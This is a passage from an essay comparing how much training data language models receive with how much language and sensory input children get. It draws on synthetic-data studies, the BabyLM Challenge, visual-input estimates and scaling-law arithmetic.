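While these experiments add facts to models or test narrow kinds of recall, other researchers have tried to improve the text from which a model first learns language. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li built *TinyStories* (2023), a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned from it to write several paragraphs of consistent, almost perfectly grammatical English, whereas models with about 125 million weights trained on ordinary text rarely produced more than a few coherent words. But the small models had to learn only the narrow world of these stories, which is much easier than learning to write about anything.

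The same year, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft published "Textbooks Are All You Need", which applied a similar idea to programming. They had a model write textbooks and exercises, varying the topic and the intended reader. Microsoft's later Phi models also learned partly from such material and did well for their size. But Lin and colleagues point out that these models are poor at recalling facts, which their developers were not trying to teach.

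Later comparisons suggest that textbooks work better as a supplement than as a model's only training text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models on web text, machine-written textbooks, rewritten web pages and mixtures of these. They measured each model's average surprisal on text it had not seen. Models trained only on textbooks did notably worse than those trained only on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks eventually did better than web text alone, but one with two thirds did not. The best mixture was about one third rewritten pages and the rest ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, it reached the same surprisal 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone.

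Rewriting web pages has since become common. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes how developers moved from having large models invent textbooks to having small models rewrite existing pages, which costs less and covers more subjects.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rewriting web pages. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on half original and half rewritten text, then averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of ordinary web text gave 13.8. The scores were 14.3 for pages rewritten as tutorials, 14.5 for lists of questions and answers, 14.8 for tables with a question and 15.3 for maths problems. Pages rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia gave only 13.1, so better prose alone did not raise the score.

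Models trained on the lessons did worse on tests of everyday common sense, and a model trained only on tutorials scored 12.3, below the one trained on ordinary web text. Some of the gain may come from training on the format of the tests, since several of them consist of maths problems or questions about a passage.

Models did not always learn most from the tidiest lessons. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, write maths problems, and found that models learned more from SmolLM2's material. This was despite only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's sampled answers containing a complete problem and solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute the result to variety, because Qwen 3's problems kept starting in the same way. Someone choosing a workbook for a child would probably pick Qwen 3's problems.

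### Who wrote the lessons?

A model already trained on a vast amount of text wrote nearly all of these lessons. TinyStories therefore does not reduce the total text that the whole process requires, because GPT-4 had to learn English before it could write simple stories.

The objection has less force if the question is how much a single learner needs. A child's teachers and the people who wrote its picture books also know far more than the child does, but we don't add everything they have read to the child's total. The objection would still matter if the lessons worked only by passing on the writer's knowledge, but several results suggest they don't. After Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on study material written by GPT-4, it got 56 per cent of the questions right, while GPT-4 got 51 per cent without the texts. Niklaus and colleagues found that a writer model with a billion weights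 was usually as good as one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from writer models with more than about eight billion.

However, even the small models that wrote the study material had already trained on trillions of tokens, and so had the models that learned from it in the experiments by Yang and Lin and their colleagues. Their results show that good study material helps a trained model learn more, but not that it could replace the earlier training.

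### Learning from a hundred million words

Since 2023, the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge have invited researchers to train the best language model they can from scratch on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child might hear by the age of twelve. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the challenge aims to make training cheaper and to produce models that are useful for studying how people learn language.

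The standard BabyLM training text includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and encyclopedia articles in simple English, but entrants can also assemble their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models from 15 participants or teams. That year, the organisers also limited each model's training to a billion words, including repeats. A smaller track allowed 10 million words of text, with a limit of 100 million including repeats.

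As in earlier years, the most popular approach was a curriculum, which gives the model easy material before hard material. The most effective approaches instead changed the model's design or its training task. The winners on language tasks included a model that learned by restoring missing words and one that chose which words to hide by how hard they were to predict. The many entries that used a curriculum were not a controlled test of the idea, and a better curriculum might still help. But neural networks already tend to learn broad patterns before fine ones, as Jones and McClelland's small transformer did, so sorting the text from easy to hard may add little.

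The table gives results from the tracks with a 100-million-word limit. The human-likeness scores measure, for example, whether the same words are difficult for a model and for human readers, and whether the model inflects invented words as people do.

| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: best baseline (GPT-BERT) | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| Text only: best new model | 23.6 | 54.4 | 39.0 |
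| Text only: GPT-2 baseline | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| With a teacher: winner | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| With a teacher: baseline | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| With images: best baseline | 7.6 | 54.7 | 31.1 |
| With images: only entry | −9.3 | 49.0 | 19.9 |

None of the new text-only models in this track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. In the 10-million-word track, however, the best new models averaged 42.3, compared with 37.4 for the best baseline. GPT-BERT learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks, which gives it more exercises from the same sentence. A similar change helped Coda-Forno and colleagues' models to reverse facts.

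The competition added learning from a teacher in 2025. Entrants could use an existing model with up to eight billion weights as the teacher, but every word the teacher supplied counted towards the student's limit of 100 million. In the winning entry, the student completed stories, a Llama model marked them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned from the marks. This entry narrowly beat the organisers' baseline, in which the teacher corrected the student's writing, but both scored far below GPT-BERT.

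That comparison is partly unfair to the teacher, because GPT-BERT also has a better design. A fairer comparison is with the GPT-2 baseline, which had the same design as the organisers' student but no teacher. The baseline averaged 36.2, and the student, which received corrections, averaged 37.3. The student was more human-like but slightly worse at the language tasks. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the small gain may not be entirely due to the teacher.

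Images did not help much either. The only entry in the image track scored below both of the organisers' baselines, and no entry had beaten them the year before. Pictures might still supply knowledge that text-only models lack, because the track put its models at a disadvantage. Half of their words were captions and the other half came from the standard text, so they had less varied language to learn from. Entrants also had to use image vectors from a fixed network. A separate paper at the same workshop beat the baselines by controlling how much the model used the image for each word, and argued that the rules of the track held models back.

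*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a new multilingual track for the challenge's fourth edition, in 2026. The track covers English, Dutch and Chinese (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). A separate competition for Chinese drew 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) lists a compact model with a curriculum among the top entries. Other top entries took account of the Chinese writing system or made the model's vectors more like brain activity. Since the entries also differed in design, we can't tell from the result how much the curriculum contributed.

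Teaching through the prompt works well for large models but not yet for models trained on this little text, even though a twelve-year-old who has heard a hundred million words can learn what a tammock is from one sentence. Charpentier and colleagues considered using prompts for some of their tests, but found that the entrants could not reliably learn from them. They cite earlier evidence that the attention heads needed for in-context learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

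## How much more data does a language model get than a child?

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording some families for a limited time, counting the words and multiplying, because no one has recorded every word from birth to adulthood. The count of words in a language model's training data is exact when the developer publishes it, but many companies keep it secret.

### A child's words

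Frank (2023) estimates in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear about 100,000 words a month if they grow up with little talk around them and about a million if they grow up with a great deal. That adds up to 6 million or 60 million words by age five and, in Frank's rounding, roughly 30 million or 200 million by 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year and could reach 400 million by 20.

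Other estimates fall mostly inside this range. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites estimates of 15 to 55 million words heard by age five, from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's research, and 10 to 35 million, from Jill Gilkerson and colleagues.

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) uses transcripts from 42 children to estimate that a typical child hears about 1,537 words an hour from adults. With 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month. If the rate never changed, the child would have heard about 34 million words by the age of five and 81 million by 12. A child one standard deviation above average would have heard 138 million by 12, and one a standard deviation below would have heard 47 million. Frank found no clear change in the rate between 8 and 36 months, but it may change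 during the school years.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) reports that the CHILDES archive of conversations with children holds only about 29 million English words. At Frank's rate, a single child hears that many in a little over four years.

The BabyLM Challenge's limit of 100 million words is therefore plausible for a child of 12 or 13 but probably a little high. Knoche points out that extending Gilkerson's figures to age 12 gives only tens of millions, which the challenge rounded up. Patel (2026) assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood, which works out to about 15 hours a day for 18 years.

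### A model's tokens

In 2023, Frank compared children with GPT-3, whose training set had 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, whose training set had about a trillion. Training sets have grown much larger since then. The table combines figures that Knoche collected with figures from three 2026 technical reports, *Kimi K2.5*, *DeepSeek-V4* and *Motif 3*.

| Model | Tokens in pretraining |
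|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 15 trillion, including images |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion |

These totals are not strictly comparable, because each developer cuts text into tokens differently. The program that cuts up Motif 3's text can merge several words into one token, and the model's developers estimate that other programs would have cut the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5's total also leaves out the tokens used to train Kimi K2, the model its developers started from.

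The table covers only pretraining. Patel notes that in later training a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

### Is the gap a million-fold?

Patel puts frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the gap with people "close to a million fold". If a person gets 200 million, the gap is 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000-fold for one trained on 100 trillion. A million-fold gap would require 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest total in the table.

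This division also counts each token as one word. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses a rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token, which lowers the range to between 37,500 and 375,000. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words.

| Person | Words so far | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, low estimate | 6 million | 4.2 million |
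| Twenty-year-old, low estimate | 30 million | 830,000 |
| Child of 12 or 13 | 100 million | 250,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 125,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 62,500 |

A language model gets about a million times as much data as a young adult who grew up with little talk and few books, but the ratio is lower for most adults. It depends heavily on the age chosen, and the right age depends on the skill being compared. A current model can explain a tax form, which a five-year-old can't do, so comparing their totals overstates how much more data the model needs for the same result.

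Frank's 2023 article put the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Most of the factors in the table are higher than that because models now train on far more text, not because researchers have lowered their estimates for children.

### What comes in through the eyes

Children also see, hear and touch things, and LeCun argues that this reverses the comparison. His 2024 estimate assumes that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

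2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun estimated that the child had received 1.15 petabytes of data. That is more than 50 times his estimate for text, which was 20 terabytes, or 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. Le (2025) reports in *Model Distillation* that LeCun calculated a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that text. LeCun concluded that text is too scarce to teach a system how the world works.

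Knoche corrected this estimate in an appendix to the essay on sample efficiency. The largest change was to lower the rate for each fibre from 10 bytes a second to 10 bits, because measurements from guinea-pig retinas suggest that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. Knoche also reduced the contribution of the second eye, since both eyes see nearly the same scene, and used a larger body of text.

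| | LeCun's figures, extended to age 12 | Knoche's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Waking seconds | 173 million | 200 million |
| Visual data, in bits | 2.8 × 10^16 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Bits per token | 16 | 4 |
| Text data, in bits | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
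| Visual data divided by text data | about 170 | 15 |

The two totals for text match only because Knoche used four times as many tokens and a quarter of the bits for each. Storing a token takes about 16 bits, but much of any text is predictable from what came before. Knoche therefore counts only new information, which he assumes is about one bit per character, or four bits for a token of about four characters. If we count storage instead, the child's visual data is only about four times the text.

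Even 15 may be too high, because the calculation's figure for text, one bit per character, leaves out nearly everything a good reader could predict, while its figure for vision still includes repetition. The retina removes some repetition before it sends a signal, but a child who looks at the same bedroom wall every night receives much the same signal each time, and the calculation counts all of it, as Knoche acknowledges. Sound, touch and the other senses would raise the child's total, and Knoche estimates they might double it.

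LeCun's comparison has also become more modest. In a 2026 talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10^14 bytes each. The visual input works out to about 7 bits per fibre per second over 16,000 hours and 2 million fibres, close to Knoche's figure. The two totals are therefore about equal, despite the article's headline.

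Token counts don't settle whether a model gets more data than a person, because they depend on how finely one divides what the person sees. Patel estimates that a person's sensory data up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a model's training text. Knoche thinks the total could match or exceed that text. Over the 100,000 waking hours that Patel's word count implies, 100 billion tokens is about 280 a second, and matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data would take about 90,000 a second. Engineers choose how many tokens represent an image, so neither rate measures how much children take in.

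Byrnes objects that a fair comparison would include the pictures that models train on, and would give blind and deafblind people their own rows in the table. The totals are so uncertain that we can't say whether a blind child or the model has received more data. If more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, as Byrnes roughly estimates, a blind twelve-year-old has received less than 2.4 × 10^13 bits, and the text in Knoche's table is over six times as much. If the other senses together supply as much as sight, as Knoche suggests they might, the blind child has received 15 times as much as the model.

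### Why a bit of sight is not worth a bit of text

The number of bits a child receives is a poor measure of how much the child learns. Suppose a child watches an elephant stand still for one minute. At Knoche's rate of 12 million bits a second, the eyes send the brain 720 million bits. At 4 bits a token, this equals 180 million tokens of text, or about 135 million words, more than the child will hear by the age of 12. But the child clearly doesn't learn more in that minute than from all the speech they hear in childhood.

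Most of the minute is repetition, since an elephant looks much the same from one second to the next. LeCun regards repetition as an advantage because a system that learns by prediction needs material in which one part helps to predict another. But repetition also means that a viewer learns less from the thousandth second of looking than from the first, even though both contribute the same number of bits.

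Much of the rest is detail that no learner could predict or would want to keep, such as the exact position of every fly on the elephant's back. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains that this is why the method behind language models works poorly on video. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but it can't feasibly do this for every possible next frame. His solution is a system that discards the unpredictable detail and predicts only what remains. If that is right, the number of bits entering the eye is a poor measure of how much a learner can use.

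The person who writes a text has already left out most of the detail. "Elephants are pregnant for almost two years" has about 45 characters and, at about one bit per character, carries about 45 bits, which the eyes deliver in roughly four millionths of a second. Yet watching one elephant for an afternoon wouldn't reveal that fact. On the other hand, a writer could fill pages describing how an elephant shifts its weight as it walks and still leave out things that a child sees at once. The number of words needed to teach as much as a second of sight therefore depends on what the learner is trying to learn.

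### Counting elephants

A narrower comparison avoids this problem by asking how often each learner meets the word "elephant". Frank estimates how many times a child has heard a word before saying it by multiplying three numbers:

N = R × t × p

R is the number of words a child hears each month, t is the age in months at which half of children say a given word, and p is that word's share of all the words spoken to children. The ages come from Wordbank, an open archive of checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. For the English words in Frank's analysis, these ages range from 14 to 35 months.

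The calculation below uses Frank's 561,000 words a month for the two-year-old and a round 100 million words for the twelve-year-old. It assumes values for t and p, namely that half of children say "elephant" at 24 months and that the word makes up 50 of every million words spoken to them. For the model's text it assumes only 10 in a million, on the guess that picture books and toys bring up elephants more often than adult writing does. It also assumes 0.75 words per token and treats all the model's text as if it were English web pages.

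| | Child at 2 | Child at 12 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 13.5 million | 100 million | 25 trillion |
| "Elephant" per million words (assumed) | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Times the learner meets "elephant" | about 670 | 5,000 | 250 million |

On these assumptions, a two-year-old has heard "elephant" nearly once a day. If half of children said the word at 14 months, they would have heard it about 390 times by then. If half said it at 35 months, they would have heard it about 980 times. The figure for the twelve-year-old is probably too high, since people presumably talk about elephants less with older children. The model's figure is probably also too high, because its training text is not all English prose. If only a third of it is, the figure would be about 80 million.

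None of these corrections comes close to closing the gap. For "elephant" to appear only 5,000 times in the model's training text, it would have to occur once in every five billion words, or once in 50,000 books of ordinary length. Whatever the exact frequencies, the word certainly appears thousands of times more often in a model's training text than in what any child hears or reads.

The result is very different if we count bits, even for elephants alone. Suppose each of the model's 250 million mentions comes in a sentence of 40 tokens. At 4 bits a token, the sentences contain 40 billion bits. A child who watches elephants at the zoo for an hour receives about 43 billion bits, although many of them are about other things in view, such as the fence.

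## Does learning from text explain the gap in data?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard. According to step 4 of the elephant argument, this gap is due to where a model gets its concepts. If that is right, a model that also learns from pictures should need far less text, and blind children should need to hear far more language than sighted children.

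The gap could have other causes. A brain may be larger than any current model, and a newborn may start with useful expectations about the world. A model learns about many more subjects than any child, and companies have had little reason to make do with less text. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it matters how much of the gap each can explain.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

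Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on what one child saw and heard. The child, Sam, sometimes wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of Sam's waking life in that period, which gave them 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances totalling about 225,000 words.

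The model learned much as word2vec does, but from pairs of video frames and utterances instead of pairs of words. One network turned each frame into a vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training moved the two vectors closer together if the frame and utterance came from the same moment, and farther apart if they did not.

The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball" or "crib", and four pictures to choose from. They compared it with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

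| Correct choices | Frames from Sam's video (22 words) | Objects on a white background (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Model trained on Sam's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

When the researchers shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched the frames, the model's score on Sam's video fell to 26.7 per cent. The model had therefore learned from what Sam saw while hearing each word. Vong and colleagues estimate that a learner could pick up many early words from ten to a hundred such pairings.

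CLIP trained on over 10,000 times as many captions as there were utterances in Sam's training set. It scored only 5 points higher than the model trained on Sam's data on scenes from Sam's life, but 65 points higher on unfamiliar pictures. Part of that 65-point lead arose because CLIP had trained on many pictures like the unfamiliar ones. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can learn to recognise the elephant in one child's picture book from a little data, but needs much more to recognise elephants in photographs, cartoons and statues.

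Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, later found similar results using 500 hours of video from Sam and two other children. On a test with 41 words, the best models for the three children scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score may be due to parents often talking about things out of view. Using about 3.5 times as much of Sam's video raised the score on the original 22 words only from 56.9 to 63.2 per cent.

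Sam's model also went through the same recordings many times. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that went through a child's video once, in the order it was recorded, apart from replaying some stored moments. It still learned which words went with which objects, but did less well than the original.

Brenden Lake, the senior researcher on the original project, told Scientific American that today's models could generalise from less input than they get. The experiments support this for matching common nouns to pictures. But the model had some help, because Sam chose where to look and Sam's family talked about what Sam was doing. The model also received written words, so it didn't have to pick them out of a stream of sound. Matching nouns to pictures is only a small part of learning a language, and these experiments do not test whether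 pictures reduce the amount of text needed for the rest.

### Can pictures replace text?

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) tested this more directly in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*. They trained small models from scratch on 64,000 to 32 million words of image captions. Some models received only the captions, and others also received the images. A third group received each image with single words from its caption, so it could not learn from how words occur together in sentences.

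With very little data, the models trained on images and single words did best at judging which words were related and at predicting features, such as that elephants are large. By 32 million words, roughly what a typical child hears by the age of five, the models trained on captions alone did as well or better. The caption-only models were also better at identifying parts of speech and relations such as "is the opposite of". Adding images to complete captions helped little, and with one training method, the models trained on both did worse than those trained on images and single words.

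The comparison may understate the value of pictures, because captions describe what is visible much more often than ordinary text does. The models trained on different sources also learned different things about words, so the images contained extra information. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that current training methods are bad at combining images and text.

Larger experiments have not found that images much reduce the amount of text a model needs, either. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), researchers trained models on different combinations of text and multimodal data, with up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding visual data to a fixed amount of text barely changed how well the models predicted text, helping slightly on one collection of text and hurting slightly on another.

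*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) offers one reason that models trained on images can do worse at grammar. With a budget of 100 million words, preparing the training text for use with images lowered a model's score by 5.71 points, even when the researchers left the images out. Putting the images back recovered 1.85 points, which was not enough to make up for the changes to the text.

Tests of grammar may also miss what models learn from pictures. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) points out that a change that affects what words mean will show up only in tests of meaning. It also reports that the BabyLM Challenge has abandoned its image track. *More Than Seeing* (2026) cites earlier work by the same team in which adding multimodal data to a fixed amount of text improved performance on spatial tasks. A model trained on pictures of elephants may be better at judging how one would fit through a gate, even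 if its grammar is no better.

Blind children provide the strongest evidence that sight doesn't explain the gap. They hear about as much language as sighted children, but if sight were what saved children from needing trillions of words, blind children would need trillions, which no one could provide. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and Byrnes both point out that blind people are no less intelligent than others. Patel says the same of deaf people, and Byrnes of people who are both deaf and blind.

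Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This argument is less convincing, because Patel doesn't count the signs they see, and a child of signing parents may receive as much language as a hearing child. The abilities of blind and deafblind people show that the amount of sensory data matters little, but they don't show that a child could do without any senses.

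*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* extends the argument to bodies. It argues that training on data from robots has not made models better at other tasks, whereas models trained on text have made robots better. That could change as methods improve, but for now neither sight nor a body looks like the main reason children need less language than models do.

### How far would a bigger model get?

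Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of performance. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion connections and the largest models at about 5 trillion weights. Knoche's figures are 150 trillion and 10 trillion. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one brain connection, but we can ask what would happen if a model's size were unlimited.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. It is often called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained:

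L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average surprisal on new text, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the surprisal a perfect model would still have, because text is not completely predictable. A/N^a is the extra surprisal from a limited number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra from limited data. Adding weights shrinks only A/N^a, so even an infinitely large model would still have all of B/D^b.

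The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given budget, developers get the lowest surprisal at the point where they can no longer gain by trading size for data. There, one per cent more weights lowers the size term by exactly as much as one per cent less data raises the data term. The size term changes by a per cent of its value and the data term by b per cent, so

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

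The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. Now suppose N becomes infinite. The size term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1 + b/a times its old value without raising L. Cutting the data by a factor s multiplies the data term by s^b, so the largest possible saving is

s = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the Hoffmann team's results from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the team's constants were wrong because its fitting program had stopped too early. The correction changes the saving only a little.

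| Constants | a | b | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. An infinitely large model, whose size term would be zero, could do equally well with a data term of 0.157, which would take about 190 billion tokens. That is still more than a thousand times the amount of language a twelve-year-old has heard.

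Patel uses the same reasoning to argue that size cannot explain the gap, giving a rough figure of ten. We can also run the calculation in the other direction, for an infinitely large model trained once on 100 million words (about 133 million tokens). The corrected formula gives this model a surprisal of 4.0, compared with 2.0 for Chinchilla. It would typically give the right next token a probability of about 2 per cent, compared with Chinchilla's 14 per cent. The exact figures are doubtful because this extrapolates the formula well below the 5 billion tokens of Hoffmann's smallest training runs.

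The formula also assumes that size and data act separately, which is not quite true. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained models over a wide range of sizes and found that the formula is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E, which leaves the expression for s unchanged but changes the fitted values of a and b. Their values imply a saving of about 7.7 times for one set of models and 2.7 times for another. The better formula therefore doesn't strengthen the case that size explains the gap.

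The figure of seven to nine applies only to models that balance size and data to minimize training compute. Many companies train a smaller model on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model has 8 billion weights and trains on 2,000 tokens per weight, the corrected constants imply that an infinitely large model could match it with about 175 times less data. Videau and colleagues found the original formula unreliable in unbalanced cases like this one, but the estimate shows that some of the data compensates for small size. A factor of 175 is still much smaller than a gap of tens or hundreds of thousands.

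Simply enlarging a model doesn't work either when data is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models only 200 million tokens of training text. With ordinary training, a model with 1.4 billion weights predicted new text less well than one with 600 million, because it had fitted its training text too closely.

More importantly, the constants describe one way of learning. A method that halved B would cut the data needed by a factor of about 6.7, and a method with a larger b could save much more. The formula therefore can't show that neural networks in general need this much data. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve", which may be right, but we can't tell from the calculation whether reaching such a curve would take a small change to current methods or something entirely new.

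### What does a child bring to the first elephant?

Evolution could have built into children some of what models have to learn from data. Patel doubts that this explains much, because the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which allows a byte for each of its 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of only four, so it needs just 2 bits, and the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes. The brain has 150 trillion connections, or 25,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each one.

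But a short rule can save a great deal of learning. For example, a few lines of code can make an image network apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an elephant looks like on the left and on the right. The genome may contain rules of this kind, or rules about what a baby finds interesting. Patel accepts something similar, suggesting that evolution found good settings and goals for learning while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. So although the genome is too small to hold knowledge of elephants, it could still hold a way of learning about animals quickly.

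Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much adults depend on what they already expect. They built a simple video game with ladders, spikes and a key, then made versions that hid familiar cues. Some versions replaced objects with plain coloured blocks, so players could no longer tell that spikes were dangerous or that a key might open a door. Others made ladders hard to distinguish from the background, or made gravity pull sideways. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers hid all the main cues about objects at once.

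A program that learned to play by exploring was largely unaffected when the researchers hid what the objects were or what they could do, because it had never used those cues. People seemed to learn the ordinary game much faster partly because they already knew a lot about games and the world. The experiment can't show where that knowledge came from. Adults have had decades to learn that ladders are for climbing, and even in the hardest version players could still rely on a basic understanding of space and of cause and effect.

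In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tried the reverse by building expectations about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned a set of simple video games nearly as quickly as people do. The program was not a neural network, and its designers had chosen expectations that suited such games. Similar help has so far improved a model trained on a child's video only modestly. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) had a program pick out the objects in each frame and follow them for a short time, which raised the score on one of the tests with Sam's video by 2.6 points over the original model.

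Expectations can help a model learn from text even if they are not about the world. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026), language models first learned to predict changing patterns on a grid, each produced by a different hidden rule. Training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns let the models then learn from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. The models had apparently learned to infer a hidden rule and apply it, which is useful for any kind of text.

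Patel also objects that even if pretraining does for a model what evolution does for a person, the model should then learn new skills as quickly as an educated adult. Instead, companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill they want a model to have. Knoche replies that a trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, or a programming tool after reading its manual once. Both can be right, because Knoche is describing what a model learns from a prompt and Patel what it learns from training. A person who has read the manual, unlike the model, can still use the tool next week without separate training.

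### Thousands of subjects

A twelve-year-old knows about elephants, school and a few hobbies. A language model also knows some tax law, organic chemistry and Hungarian, so it needs part of its extra data to learn more subjects than any child knows.

Models need a particularly large amount of text to learn obscure facts. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in a model's training text mentioned both a trivia question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a large model of the time, answered about a quarter of the questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than half when there were around ten thousand. Larger models did better on rare facts, but still poorly. More recent training methods can teach obscure facts more reliably, as Lin and colleagues showed with varied study material, but they require producing many more words about each fact.

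Language models are trained on so much text about elephants partly because developers are collecting text about everything else. Suppose developers want a model to learn a fact that appears once in every 10 billion words, and the fact must appear 1,000 times in the training text for the model to learn it. They then need 10 trillion words of ordinary text. If "elephant" makes up ten of every million words, that text mentions elephants 100 million times. The model may have learned that elephants are large, grey mammals after a tiny fraction of those mentions.

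Experiments with small amounts of text also suggest that knowledge about things benefits more from a larger model than grammar does. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models with between 13 million and 1.2 billion weights on 10 to 100 million words. Scores on a grammar test soon levelled off as the models grew. Scores on a test of what properties things have, and whether members of a category share them, kept rising with model size, especially with 50 million words or more. The researchers suggest that such knowledge takes more memory because a model has to store many separate associations.

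Breadth can't explain the whole gap, because a model needs many documents to learn even a single fact, while a person can sometimes remember an odd fact after reading it once. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that a model can sometimes reproduce a whole page after training on it once, which very few people can do, so the difference is not simply that people have better memories. But a model that can repeat a page may still be unable to use the facts in it, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies.

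### Getting more from the same text

While new text was plentiful, companies could usually improve a model more cheaply by adding text than by making the model learn more from the text they had. That may change. According to Kim and colleagues, computing power for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only about 3 per cent.

The simplest way to train a model on less text is to reuse the text. Repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further repetition eventually makes a model worse, and Kim and colleagues looked for ways to avoid this. They used much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training so that it can't fit every chance detail of the text. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several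 models separately and combined their predictions, because each had learned slightly different things from the same text.

These changes lowered the best achievable surprisal from 3.75 to an estimated 3.17 with 200 million tokens. The savings below are relative to ordinary training that repeats its text, except in the maths test.

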